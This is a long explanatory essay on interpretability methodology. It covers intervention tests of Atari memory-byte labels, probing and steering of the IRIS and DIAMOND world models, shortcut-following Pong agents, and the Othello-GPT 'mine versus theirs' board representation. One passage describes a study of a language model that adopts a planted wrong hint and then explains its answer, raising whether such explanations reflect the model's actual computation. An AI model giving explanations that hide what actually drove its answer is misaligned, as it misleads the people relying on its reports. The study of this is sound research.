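The machine is "fully known" in the sense that there is an exact rule for what every instruction does, but these rules don't include names for the bytes. The code on the Assault cartridge determines everything byte 16 does, but a person still has to decide whether to call it "player x-position". Because the machine is fully known, that person can test the name against the complete behaviour of the program.

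### A joystick with no apparent effect

To test the gradients, Maier and colleagues ran the Space Invaders cartridge for 35 seconds, until the cannon and the invaders were on the screen. They computed how each pixel depends on pushing the joystick to the right. Pushing it moves the cannon, but the straightforward gradient was zero for every pixel, as if the joystick had no effect on the screen.

The gradient becomes zero where the program turns the cannon's position into a picture. In simplified form, the program lights the pixel in column *i* if *i* equals the cannon's column *x*, which is a whole number. Changing *x* from 40 to 41 changes the picture, but changing it to 40.001 does nothing because the console has no such column. A derivative measures the response to tiny changes, so zero is correct here, but it can't be used to determine whether the joystick matters.

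Maier and colleagues restored the gradient with a method from image-processing networks that lets an object sit between two columns and divides its brightness between them. At position 40.25, column 40 gets 75% of the brightness and column 41 gets 25%, so any small movement now changes the pixels. The cannon is several columns wide, and its inner pixels lose as much brightness as they gain when it moves, so only its edges change. In the resulting map, all of the gradient was on those edges. They also computed which joystick direction moves the cannon to the right, and got +35.7 for right, −35.7 for left, and 0 for up and down.

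The repaired gradient is correct, but Maier and colleagues knew where the original had failed and made the repair there. Someone studying an unfamiliar network would not know where to make it. An intervention needs no such repair, because running the game twice from the same saved state, once with the joystick pushed right and once with it centred, will produce two different pictures.

The paper presents the example as a proof of concept and does not rank attribution methods or study a trained agent. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published such a ranking on this machine or used the machine to audit the labels in AtariARI or OCAtari. The audit procedure is fairly simple, though, and doesn't require gradients.

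### Testing the label on one byte

Watching memory is a good way to find candidates. JAXAtari's *RAMStateDeltas* script, for example, displays the console's 128 bytes of memory and highlights those that changed since the previous frame. But a display copy changes whenever the original does, so the script highlights both. To tell them apart, the researcher has to write to memory. The script's predecessor let users edit bytes by hand, and *OCAtari* lets programs edit them.

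A test of one label could go like this:

1. Pause the game and save its complete state, which includes the 128 bytes, the processor's registers, the timer, the video chip's settings and any extra memory on the cartridge.
2. Run two copies from this state with the same joystick inputs, change nothing, and check that they stay identical.
3. Choose a new value for the byte and write down what the label predicts, both for the next frame and for later ones.
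4. Restore the saved state in both copies and write the new value into one of them.
5. Run both with the same inputs, comparing the pictures and all of memory after each frame.
6. Repeat with other values and from other moments in the game.

The second step is worth the time. Maier and colleagues found a game whose demonstration mode takes random numbers from the initial contents of the cartridge's extra memory. Xitari filled that memory using the computer's clock, even when the user had fixed the random seed, so the picture differed from run to run. Comparing the 128 ordinary bytes did not reveal the difference. Someone who restarted the game for each run without restoring the complete state could easily have blamed the difference on an edited byte.

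#### The cannon's position in Assault

Byte 16 in Assault, which stores the cannon's column in two halves, is a good candidate because its coding is known. Suppose this byte is 103 in the saved state, which puts the cannon at column 84. OCAtari's formula gives 5 for column 60, so the researcher writes 5 to the byte.

If the label names the variable the game computes with, the cannon should appear at column 60 and stay there until the player moves it. When the player pushes right in both copies, the two cannons should move together, 24 columns apart, until one of them reaches the edge of its range. The byte should change from 5 to 245 for column 61 and then to 229 for column 62. If the player fires, the shot should start from the new position.

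The other possible results depend on when the game rewrites the byte:

| What byte 16 is | Next frame | Later frames |
|---|---|---|
| The position the game computes with | Cannon at column 60 | Cannon moves on from column 60 |
| A display copy, rewritten after drawing | Cannon at column 60 | Cannon returns to its old path |
| A display copy, rewritten before drawing | No change | No change |
| A byte unrelated to the cannon | No change in the cannon | No change in the cannon |

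The last two rows are a problem if the game refreshes its display copy just before drawing. An edit made between frames is then overwritten before it reaches the screen, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the byte has nothing to do with the cannon. The researcher can avoid this by stopping the emulator mid-frame, after the game has computed the byte but before it has drawn the cannon, and making the edit then. On a fully known machine, the researcher can also log every instruction that reads the byte. If only the drawing code reads it, the byte is probably a display copy.

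"Probably" is needed because the Atari's video chip detects when two drawn objects overlap, and a program can read the result. If a game uses this to decide whether a shot has hit the cannon, the cannon's drawn position affects whether the player survives. A value that the game uses only for drawing can therefore affect play, so the researcher should check for hits as well as movement.

There is no published result for byte 16, and its format doesn't show whether it is a display copy or the only record of the position. The byte is already in the form the video chip needs, as one would expect of a display copy. But with so little memory, a programmer might well have kept the position only in that form.

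#### The score in Assault

Assault stores two decimal digits of the score in each byte, using four bits for each digit, so a score of 12,345 is stored in bytes 0, 1 and 2 as 1, 35 and 69. To change the last two digits to 90, the researcher writes 144 into byte 2, and the score on the screen should become 12,390.

At this point the test has shown very little. The score doesn't change until the player earns points, so the screen could show 12,390 for hundreds of frames even if byte 2 is a display copy that the game refreshes only after a hit. The joystick inputs therefore have to include a successful shot. The two copies of the game are otherwise identical, so the same inputs will hit the same enemy in both unless the score affects something else in the game.

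Suppose the hit is worth 21 points, so the score in the unedited game becomes 12,366. The edited game has two main possible outcomes. If the program adds points directly to these bytes, the score becomes 12,411, and byte 1 goes from 35 to 36 because 90 + 21 carries into the hundreds. That would be good evidence that the three bytes form a single variable and that three separate labels describe only its parts. If the program keeps the total somewhere else and copies the digits over, the score becomes 12,366 and the edit is lost.

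The choice of value matters more for the score than for the cannon, because only 100 of the 256 values a byte can hold represent pairs of decimal digits. If the researcher writes 74, the byte contains the "digits" 4 and 10, a state that the game never reaches by itself. What the game does next then reveals little about how it normally keeps score. The researcher can avoid this problem by taking the new value from another moment of real play, as an interchange intervention does.

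The position and the score also differ in their causal effects. The position affects where shots start and whether enemies hit the player, while the score may affect only later scores. If enemies behave differently after the score byte is edited, the label "score" is incomplete. The game may get harder as the score rises, or the byte may have a second use that nobody has noticed.

#### What a byte edit cannot reach

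Combat keeps its tanks' positions outside the 128 bytes, and *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, the ladders in Kangaroo. Their positions are fixed and the game doesn't store them in memory, so editing a byte of memory won't move a ladder. The console built by Maier and colleagues includes the cartridge and the video chip, so a researcher could in principle edit these parts in the same way.

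Delfosse and colleagues took a different approach to the labelling problem in JAXtari, rewriting more than 45 games by hand with named variables for things like the ball's velocity in Pong. (JAXtari is separate from the similarly named JAX emulator by Maier and colleagues.) A researcher can set any of the named variables between two steps of the game, and doesn't have to guess which number holds the velocity, because the program computes with the variable of that name.

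However, these names belong to the rewritten games. Delfosse and colleagues aim for games that play and train agents in much the same way as the originals, but deliberately don't reproduce the original memory. A correct list of variables for their Pong therefore can't be relied on to check labels for the bytes of the 1970s cartridge.

### How many edits are enough

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026), which came a month after the differentiable Atari, is the closest thing to a comparison of methods on this hardware. It used ten simulated systems, including a gas, a gene network and the 6502 chip, but not the Atari console or any library's labels. For each system, the researchers wrote an explanation known to be correct, such as a description of the chip's transistors in terms of logic gates or processor instructions,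 and versions with deliberate errors. They then tested whether more than thirty scores could distinguish the correct explanations from the wrong ones, requiring an error of at most 0.10 for correct explanations and at least 0.15 for wrong ones.

Scores that compare outputs, or that measure how well a probe can decode the variables, did not do this reliably. Scores based on interventions did best. The paper's own score, the causal abstraction error, works much like the test for byte 16. Computing it involves making a change in the explanation ("the cannon is at column 60") and the matching change in the system (5 in byte 16), running both, translating the system's result back into the explanation's terms and measuring the difference. The score is the average difference over many random changes.

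Méloux and colleagues also built six small test cases with errors that are hard to notice. Interchange intervention accuracy detected two of the six. The causal abstraction error detected four when it changed only the variables that the explanation mentions, and all six when it also changed the omitted ones. For an Atari label, this extra check would mean editing bytes supposedly unrelated to the cannon and confirming that the cannon doesn't react. The check would catch, for instance, a missing speed variable, which swapping positions can miss.

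This is a good reason to add the check, but the evidence for it doesn't come from the 6502. The correct explanations of the chip leave out no variables, so there was nothing extra to change, and the same is true of most of the ten systems. Méloux and colleagues also designed both the winning score and the errors it had to find, so it would be useful to test the score on errors chosen by someone else.

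Their results on sample size apply more directly. For most systems, 30 random interventions were enough to expose a wrong explanation almost every time. More interventions are needed when the error is rare. In one experiment, a small network ranked the numbers in a list, and the explanation being tested was wrong only when the first number was the smallest. In a random list of 12, that happens one time in 12. The number of interventions needed grew in proportion to the list's length, at about 2.5 per item, and did not depend on the network's size.

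If an Atari label is wrong for only one of a byte's 256 values, thirty random edits have an 11% chance of including that value, and a 95% chance would take 766 edits. Random edits are a poor choice here, since the researcher can try all 256 values.

Testing every combination of values is practical for up to about four bytes. Maier and colleagues report that their JAX version runs about 3.1 million steps of Pong per second on one graphics card when it plays many games at once. If each step is a frame, testing every combination of values for two bytes for 60 frames would take a little over a second, three bytes about five and a half minutes, and four most of a day. Five would take more than eight months, so a label error that depends on five or more bytes at once can be found only by sampling or by reading the code.

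## Networks trained on Atari: what can be decoded and what is used

A label can pass every test on the console and still be wrong for a network that plays the game. The network has its own state. It receives only pictures, not the 128 bytes, and nothing in its training requires it to keep the same quantities as the program. If edits to byte 16 confirm that Assault computes with the cannon's column, the label is right for Assault. Only tests on the network can establish whether part of its state holds the cannon's column and whether the network uses it.

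A network and the game program can use different variables. A score that the program draws and never reads back doesn't affect the game, but it appears in every frame the network receives, so the network can come to depend on it. The program uses the ball's velocity to run the game, but a network has to infer it from several frames or act without it.

Researchers have run such tests on two types of network, agents and world models. An agent takes in pictures and chooses joystick moves. It is trained by reinforcement learning, which makes moves that lead to a higher score more likely. A world model is a learned simulator that predicts the next picture from recent pictures and moves.

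### Reading the ball's position out of a simulator

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, on Breakout and Pong. In IRIS, an image coder turns each 64-by-64 picture into a 4-by-4 grid of tokens, each chosen from a list of 512. A transformer (the type of network behind language models) then predicts the tokens of the next picture. DIAMOND produces the next picture by gradually removing noise.

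For 10,000 frames of each game, Zhang recorded the networks' states and took the correct answers from AtariARI's labels. A missing offset in a label is harmless here, but a byte that packs two numbers together would lower the score. The score is R², which is 1 minus the probe's squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average. A perfect probe gets 1, always guessing the average gets 0, and anything worse is negative. These are the results for linear probes on Breakout:

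| What the probe reads | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.9989 | 0.9998 |
| Random model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| IRIS, best layer | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.9994 | 1.0000 |
| DIAMOND, best layer | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score are the least informative, because a probe gets almost the same result from the picture alone. Breakout's paddle moves along one row. Suppose it is three pixels wide, with brightness 1 on a black background, and covers columns 20, 21 and 22. Multiplying each pixel's brightness by its column number, adding up the row and dividing by three gives 21, the paddle's centre. If the paddle moves one column to the right, the result is 22. This formula is linear, so a linear probe can learn it directly from the pixels. A weighted sum of the brick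 pixels similarly gives the score, because each missing brick was worth a fixed number of points.

The random model is a less useful baseline. It does worse than guessing even on the paddle, which is odd because an untrained network's state normally still depends on the picture. An untrained network scored far above guessing in Anand and colleagues' tests.

The ball is plainly visible in the picture, but it covers only a few pixels and appears in a different place in almost every frame, so a linear probe has trouble learning a weight for each place from 10,000 examples. Both simulators make the ball's position much easier to read. This shows something about how they arrange information, although the readings are rough. If the ball is typically 40 columns from its average position, an R² of 0.85 leaves a typical error of about 15 columns.

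In IRIS, most of the information about position can already be decoded before the transformer. A probe for horizontal position scores 0.83 on the image coder, and the best transformer layer adds only 0.02. Zhang suggests that the coder handles where things are and the transformer handles how they change. That may be right, but then a probe for position gives little information about the transformer, which makes the predictions. A probe for velocity would be more relevant, but velocity is not among the labels Zhang used.

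In DIAMOND, which layer appears to contain the ball's position depends on the probe. At one late stage, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position scores −0.27, but a small neural network probe scores 0.91, so the information is present in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

### Pushing the state along the probe's direction

Zhang then tried to show that IRIS uses what the probes find. A linear probe has one weight for each number in the network's state, and these weights define a direction, the one along which the probe's reading rises fastest. Zhang scaled this direction to length 1, called it *ŵ*, and pushed the state *h* along it:

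$$h' = h + \alpha\,\hat{w}$$

Here α is the size of the push. After each push, Zhang measured how much the predicted probabilities for the next token had changed, using the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. In the middle of IRIS's transformer, the correlation between the size of the push and the KL divergence was 0.97 for the ball's horizontal position, its vertical position and the paddle. Zhang concluded that the network uses these directions.

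However, almost any direction that affects the output at all would give this result. The KL divergence is zero when there is no push, and it can't be negative, so it has its minimum there. Near a minimum, a smooth curve looks like a parabola:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\alpha)\approx c\,\alpha^2$$

The constant *c* depends on the direction and measures how sensitive the predictions are to it. If the pushes are spread evenly from zero to some maximum, the correlation between α and *c*α² is √15/4, or 0.968, for every positive *c*. So the reported 0.97 is what one would expect whether the direction means "ball position", "brick colour", or nothing a person could name.

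The size of the change is more informative, and for the ball it is tiny. At α = 40, the KL divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball. Suppose IRIS gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%. If a push changes these to 88% and 12%, the KL divergence is 0.002. If it changes them to 80% and 20%, the divergence is about 0.037. Even if the 0.002 is an average over a picture's 16 tokens and all of the change falls on the token containing the ball, that token's 90% would drop only to about 81%. It would still be the most likely token, so the predicted picture would usually stay the same.

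Zhang infers from the 16-fold difference that the network relies more on the paddle than on the ball. But a push of 40 along the paddle direction may correspond to moving the paddle halfway across the screen, while the same push along the ball direction moves the ball only two columns. Comparing the two effects requires knowing how far each push shifts the probe's reading.

The KL divergence also doesn't measure whether the predicted ball moves left or right, which is the most important part of the result. If IRIS uses this direction as the ball's horizontal position, a positive push should move the predicted ball right and a negative push should move it left. Both pushes raise the KL divergence, but so would a push that blurred the bricks without moving the ball.

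### Controls for one variable in particular

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, separates four properties that researchers tend to run together. A variable can be present in a network, attributed to a component, perturbable, or causally used, and none of the first three implies the last. The paper is about language models, but its terms fit the Breakout experiments well:

| Property | What it would mean for the ball in IRIS | Evidence in Zhang |
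|---|---|---|
| Present | A probe can predict the ball's position | R² of 0.85 and 0.58 |
| Attributed | Replacing the tokens that contain the ball disrupts the prediction | Replacing tokens that contain objects does the most damage |
| Perturbable | Pushing the state along the probe's direction changes the prediction | KL divergence rises with the push |
| Causally used | Changing the stored position moves the predicted ball to match | None reported |

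The token experiment in the second row replaced one token at a time with zeros, an average or a random entry from the list. The tokens ranked in nearly the same order under all three replacements. The most important token covered part of the score and the bricks, and replacing it gave a KL divergence above 1, at least 500 times that of the strongest push along the ball's direction. IRIS therefore depends on that corner of the picture, but the experiment doesn't identify which quantity there matters.

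Zhang does not report the obvious control for the third row, a push of the same length along a random direction. This would show the background level of sensitivity, which isn't always low. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), researchers pushed language models from Chinese towards English. Random pushes usually had much less effect than pushes along the direction they had identified, but they also moved some of Alibaba's larger Qwen models noticeably towards English.

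Eftekharizadeh shows that finding an edit with a larger effect than a random one may not be enough to establish that a model uses a variable. A language model answers a multiple-choice question after reading that an expert chose a particular wrong option. This hint raises the rate of that wrong answer by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. The model then explains its answer, and the experiment tests whether the computation behind the explanation uses the model's record of the hint. In the strongest case, a fitted direction recovered the hinted option with an R² of 0.95, and editing the state along it changed the explanation more than editing along a random direction of similar geometry.

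Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the labels, so that each training example had the wrong option attached, and fitted a new direction with the same procedure. This direction could not represent the hint, yet editing along it reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, which leaves at most 24 to 39% that could be due to the hint itself. Under a rule the paper fixed before the test, the result counts only if a control reproduces clearly less than half of the effect, so this result does not count.

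The same control would take little extra work on IRIS. Zhang had already trained probes on shuffled labels to confirm that they score below zero, so those probes' directions were available for the push experiment. The researcher would also need to measure how much each edit changes the state, another check from Eftekharizadeh. Edits along two directions of the same length can change the state by different amounts, particularly when the edit erases or replaces whatever lies along the direction.

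Failing such a control would not prove that IRIS ignores the ball. Eftekharizadeh treats a failed control as "not established", since the network might use the variable through a direction nobody tried. IRIS has to put the ball somewhere in the next picture, so something in its state must determine where, but that may not be the direction the probe found. A probe can pick up any pattern that helps it predict, even one the network doesn't use. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment that restricted probes to directions with a large effect on later computation. Their median accuracy at detecting concepts fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, but they became much better at steering the network. Much of what the unrestricted probes had learned helped them predict but had little effect on later computation.

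The most direct test is to move the ball inside the simulator and watch where it goes. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, did this for a much simpler world in which two discs move around a box and collide. They edited the simulator's 192-number state once, then let the simulator run for 12 steps without further input. To pass, the edit had to put the right disc on the right path, and several controls had to fail: no edit, a random edit of equal size, an edit meant for the other disc, and an edit meant for another moment.

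Edits to a disc's velocity passed in two of three freshly trained copies of the simulator. The third copy passed when there was a collision but not when there was none, because only 71% of those cases succeeded and the test required 80%. Random edits of the same size passed in none of the copies. Edits to a disc's position failed the comparison with the controls. This was a side experiment on a different type of simulator, so it doesn't settle anything about IRIS. But Zhang's ball and paddle labels give positions, and a specific effect was harder to demonstrate for position than for velocity.

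A high probe score doesn't show that a simulator can keep track of the ball either. In Pong, Zhang's linear probes read the ball's position from DIAMOND with an R² of 0.98. For *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), Lu, Xia and colleagues trained their own copy of DIAMOND and four other simulators, then let an outside agent play inside them. Balls vanished, reversed direction for no reason or bounced incorrectly, and in DIAMOND the player's paddle disappeared. The agent that had learned alongside DIAMOND scored 19.7 in the real game, on a scale from −21 to 21, while a new agent that learned only inside the finished simulator scored −9.6.

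These results are compatible. Zhang decoded the ball's position from the simulator's state on frames from the real game, where the ball is visible in the input. Lu and colleagues examined frames the simulator had generated from its own earlier output, where any error carries over into the next frame. The simulator may not preserve the ball's position across generated frames, even if that position can be decoded from its state on real ones.

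### Agents that follow the wrong paddle

In Pong, the computer's paddle moves up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. The paddle therefore follows the ball with a short delay, so an agent could work out roughly where the ball is by looking at the computer's paddle.

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues built agents that choose moves with a decision tree over named quantities, such as the distance between two objects, so that a person can read the rule behind each move. In the Pong example they examined, the tree used the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. They found that the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation above 0.99. The opponent's paddle may even be the more reliable guide, because the ball flickers on screen.

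In a test that included ordinary networks, the opponent was invisible but kept playing. Both the decision-tree agents and the networks dropped to about the level of random play. Before this test, importance maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect a network's choice, had marked the ball and both paddles. Anyone looking at these maps would have concluded that the networks were using the right parts of the picture.

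Removing the opponent from the decision-tree agents' inputs made them play well whether or not the opponent was visible, often by returning the ball in steep shots that the opponent had trouble reaching.

The correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle makes probe scores hard to interpret. If a network stored only the paddle's height, a probe trained to predict the ball's height from it would have an R² equal to the square of the correlation, or about 0.98. Zhang's linear probes for the ball in Pong score 0.97 on IRIS and 0.98 on DIAMOND. Those simulators must represent more than the paddle's height, since they have to draw the ball, and the paddle reveals nothing about its horizontal position. But for the vertical position, a score of 0.98 on normal play can't show whether a network tracks the ball or the opponent's paddle. Running the same probe on frames in which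 the two heights differ would show which one it tracks.

Hiding the opponent has a weakness as a test. The agent has never seen a picture with one paddle, so it might fail because the picture is strange and not because it needed the paddle to locate the ball. In a second altered version, the opponent stays visible but stops moving whenever the ball is on its way to the agent. The paddle's height is then out of date just when the agent needs it. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, compared agents that received the game in different formats:

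| What the agent receives | Normal Pong | Opponent stops | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale picture | 21 | −4.38 | not reported |
| Picture with only the objects left in | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| White boxes where the objects are | 21 | 11.25 | 21 |
| List of object positions and properties | 21 | −21 | −20.88 |

All four agents get perfect scores in normal Pong. When the opponent stops, the agent with the list loses every point, while the score of the agent that sees only the objects hardly changes. The variable an agent uses therefore depends on how the agent receives the game, even when the game, the labels, the training method and the final score are the same.

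Blüml and colleagues think the masked images help because convolutional networks, which process neighbouring pixels together, tend to respond to things that touch, and the ball touches the agent's paddle. That can't be the whole explanation, since the greyscale agent is also convolutional. The agent given white boxes also does worse against a stationary opponent than against an invisible one, which suggests that it still responds somewhat to a visible opponent.

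The altered game itself relies on labels for the console's memory. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that a program reads the byte for the ball's horizontal speed and, whenever the ball is heading for the agent, overwrites the opponent's height with its previous value. If either byte were only a copy used for display, the edit might not have the intended effect.

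The correlation that misled the agents also caused an error in a tool for labelling memory. In *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) used a program that searches for formulas describing how each byte of Pong's memory changes from frame to frame. It correctly identified byte 58 as the ball's horizontal speed and byte 56 as its vertical speed. The researchers checked such results by editing the bytes. Setting the horizontal speed to zero, for example, makes the ball move straight up or down. But the program also produced a wrong formula for the opponent's paddle, in which the paddle moves by the ball's vertical speed. This formula is simpler than the true rule and fits nearly every frame.

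An edit that puts the ball above the opponent's paddle and makes the ball move down can separate the two rules. The formula then predicts that the paddle will go down, while the true rule sends it up. Dillies and colleagues propose adding such interventions to their tool so that it can correct these mistakes itself.

### Edited screens and altered games

Researchers were already using edited games to test explanations of agents in 2019. One popular explanation was that agents playing Breakout learn to tunnel through the wall of bricks and aim the ball at the tunnel, so that it bounces around behind the wall and scores quickly. Importance maps seemed to support this because they highlighted the area around the tunnel.

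Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, used an editable version of the game to move the gap. They shifted the bricks sideways or mirrored the wall, sometimes along with the ball and paddle. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the map's bright area should have moved with the gap. Instead it became fainter when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right, and the mirrored screens didn't produce mirrored maps. The bright area depended on where things were on the screen, so "tunnel" was the wrong name for what it marked. The experiment didn't measure the agent's shots, so it doesn't show whether the agent ever aimed at a gap.

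Their experiment with Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, showed the opposite pattern. The maps often marked the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues reset the score during play, randomised it, froze it or made it count down. The agent earned less reward, often because it died early, so it did depend on the displayed score. But the maps stayed nearly the same under all four edits, and changes in them were only weakly correlated with changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27), so the maps alone could not have shown which edits would do the most harm.

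They also reviewed the literature and found 11 papers that made a total of 46 claims about agents based on such maps. Only three of those claims came with further experimental evidence.

By 2025, Delfosse and colleagues had made over 224 altered versions of more than 33 Atari games, mostly by editing memory. They concentrated on changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. In one version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the cars stand still. In one version of Space Invaders, the player's shields move sideways by one to three pixels. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of 15 selected games. About 130 people played the same 15 games, and their scores rose on 13 of them.

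The comparison slightly favors the human players. They played the altered version last, after about half an hour with the original, and unlike the agents, they could keep learning as they played. Practice may explain part of their improvement, but it would not explain why an agent that can dodge moving cars has trouble with parked ones.

The 2025 paper attributes the losses to shortcuts like the one in Pong. That is plausible, but a score is a total, like the KL divergence in Zhang's experiment, so a lower one shows only that the agent depended on something the edit changed, not what that was. An agent might fail at Freeway because it times its crossing by the cars' movement, or because four consecutive frames with no moving cars put its network into a state that training never covered. Distinguishing these explanations would require predicting a particular mistake, such as the agent waiting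 for a car that never arrives, and checking whether it occurs.

Delfosse and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 on 15 of the games they had rewritten for JAXtari, where changing a rule takes a few lines of code. Agents trained on the normal versions again did worse on most of the altered ones, including simplified games and games in which only the objects' appearance had changed. They warn that some edits change the goal or the best strategy, so an agent can do worse without having learned anything wrong. They therefore sort the edits by what each one changes, such as appearance, movement, rewards or difficulty. Researchers have identified the variable that some agents were following in Pong, but for most of the other games they know only that the score fell.

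## Othello: black and white, or mine and theirs

In the Atari experiments, researchers often knew that a network depended on something without knowing what to call it. In work on the board game Othello, researchers found the right information inside a network but tested for it using unsuitable labels, which misled them about how the network stored it.

Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so anyone who has only a list of the moves must replay the game to know the colour of each disc.

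Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer only to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games, each written as a list of random legal moves. The training data contained no boards or rules. On new games, the network's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. To check that the network hadn't memorised games, they trained another copy without any game that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its top choice was illegal 0.02% of the time.

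A network that does this well probably tracks the board in some form, so Li and colleagues trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, but nonlinear probes, small networks with one hidden layer, did very well. On a randomly initialised network, the nonlinear probes did barely better than the linear ones, so the probes' own computation doesn't explain their accuracy on the trained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

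Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network and changed the labels. Instead of a disc's colour, their linear probe predicted whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). These are the error rates at the best layer:

| Probe and labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
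|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear: black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear: mine, theirs, empty | not tested | 0.4% |

With the new labels, the simplest kind of probe beat the nonlinear one.

### Why a linear probe can't follow the colour

Suppose black opens at C5, which turns the white disc on D5 black. White replies at C6 and turns it back. Meanwhile, the black disc on E5 stays as it is. The two sets of labels describe these squares very differently:

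| Position | To move | E5 | D5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Black | black, mine | white, theirs |
| After black plays C5 | White | black, theirs | black, theirs |
| After white plays C6 | Black | black, mine | white, theirs |

E5 keeps its colour while its relative label swaps every turn. D5 changes colour twice but is "theirs" throughout.

Suppose the network stores *s* = +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and separately stores *t* = +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when *s* and *t* have the same sign. A linear probe computes a score *ws* + *vt* + *b*, which should be positive for black and negative for white. The scores for the two black cases are *w* + *v* + *b* and −*w* − *v* + *b*, which add up to 2*b*, so *b* must be positive. The scores for the two white cases are *w* − *v* + *b* and −*w* + *v* + *b*, which also add up to 2*b*, so *b* must be negative.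 No choice of weights satisfies both conditions. A nonlinear probe can combine *s* and *t* into the colour, and Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, suspects that the original nonlinear probes did this.

The argument also roughly predicts the linear probe's error rate. In the data from Li and colleagues, about 47% of squares are occupied. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed black or white at random for the rest would be wrong 23.5% of the time, close to the 20.4% and 25.0% in the table.

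Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, uses a stricter baseline, a predictor that has no access to the network. The predictor is given who placed a disc on each square and when, but ignores all later changes of colour, and it gets 80% of squares right. Garg's linear colour probe, which reads the network's activations, gets 74.5%, so its score is no evidence that the network computes which discs change colour. On the labels "mine" and "theirs", the linear probe gets 98.6% and the predictor gets 81%.

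The relative labels suit the task because the network has to predict moves for both players. The rules are the same for each, so one set of calculations can serve both if the network represents the board from the point of view of whoever moves next. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) make the same argument in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, and they found that a linear probe works even on a network with a single layer.

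Nanda recalls that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted a hidden linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, an author of both papers, had expected a truly nonlinear one. One clue came from neuron 1393 in layer 5, which seemed to respond when D1 was white and E2 was black on odd-numbered moves, and to the reverse on even-numbered moves. Nanda then trained a colour probe on only the odd or only the even moves. It was almost perfect on those moves, and reversing its answers made it work reasonably well on the others.

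A poor probe score had led careful researchers to a wrong conclusion because the labels held the right information in a form the network does not use. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions".

### Flipping a disc inside the network

Both teams tested whether the network uses the board it stores, which neither probe score shows. They edited the network's activations to change one square of that board, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board.

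Li and colleagues picked a disc to flip in a partly finished game, such as a white one on E6. They used gradient descent to adjust the activations at the latest move, pushing the nonlinear probe towards reporting a black disc. They had to repeat this in each layer from the fourth onward. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the original colour, presumably because it could still use unedited information about the game.

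Nanda and colleagues turned "theirs" into "mine" by adding a vector in the linear probe's "mine" direction to the activations at each layer. They could also erase a disc by adding one in the "empty" direction.

Both teams measured success in the same way. If the altered board has eight legal moves, they take the network's eight most probable moves and compare the two lists. If seven match, the network has proposed one illegal move and missed one legal move, which counts as two errors. The table gives the average number of errors over 1,000 cases, with the unedited network's errors for comparison:

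| Edit | Probe | After edit | No edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, reachable board | Nonlinear, colour | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| Flip a disc, unreachable board | Nonlinear, colour | 0.06 | 2.59 |
| Flip a disc | Linear, mine or theirs | 0.10 | 2.72 |
| Erase a disc | Linear, empty | 0.02 | 2.73 |

The first two rows are from Li and colleagues and the others from Nanda and colleagues. "Unreachable" boards can't arise in legal play, so none appeared in the network's training data. Since each wrong move counts twice, an average of 0.12 means that at least 94% of the edits produced exactly the right list. This is strong evidence that the network uses its record of the board. It is also much more specific than the evidence from the Breakout experiment in the previous section, which measured only how much a prediction changed.

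The results give less direct evidence about which labels are right, because edits based on either set succeed. Within a single position, both sets of labels describe the same change. On white's turn, for example, making a black disc white also turns "theirs" into "mine". The nonlinear edit computes a new direction for each position, so it can push one way on black's turns and the opposite way on white's. The linear edit uses the same direction whoever is about to move. If the test cases include both players' turns, as they probably do, this direction makes a disc black on black's turns and white on white's, which we would expect if the model stores "mine" rather than colour.

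Neither paper reports the obvious control of editing along the direction of the linear colour probe. This edit should have very little effect if the relative labels are right.

### The board is only part of the mechanism

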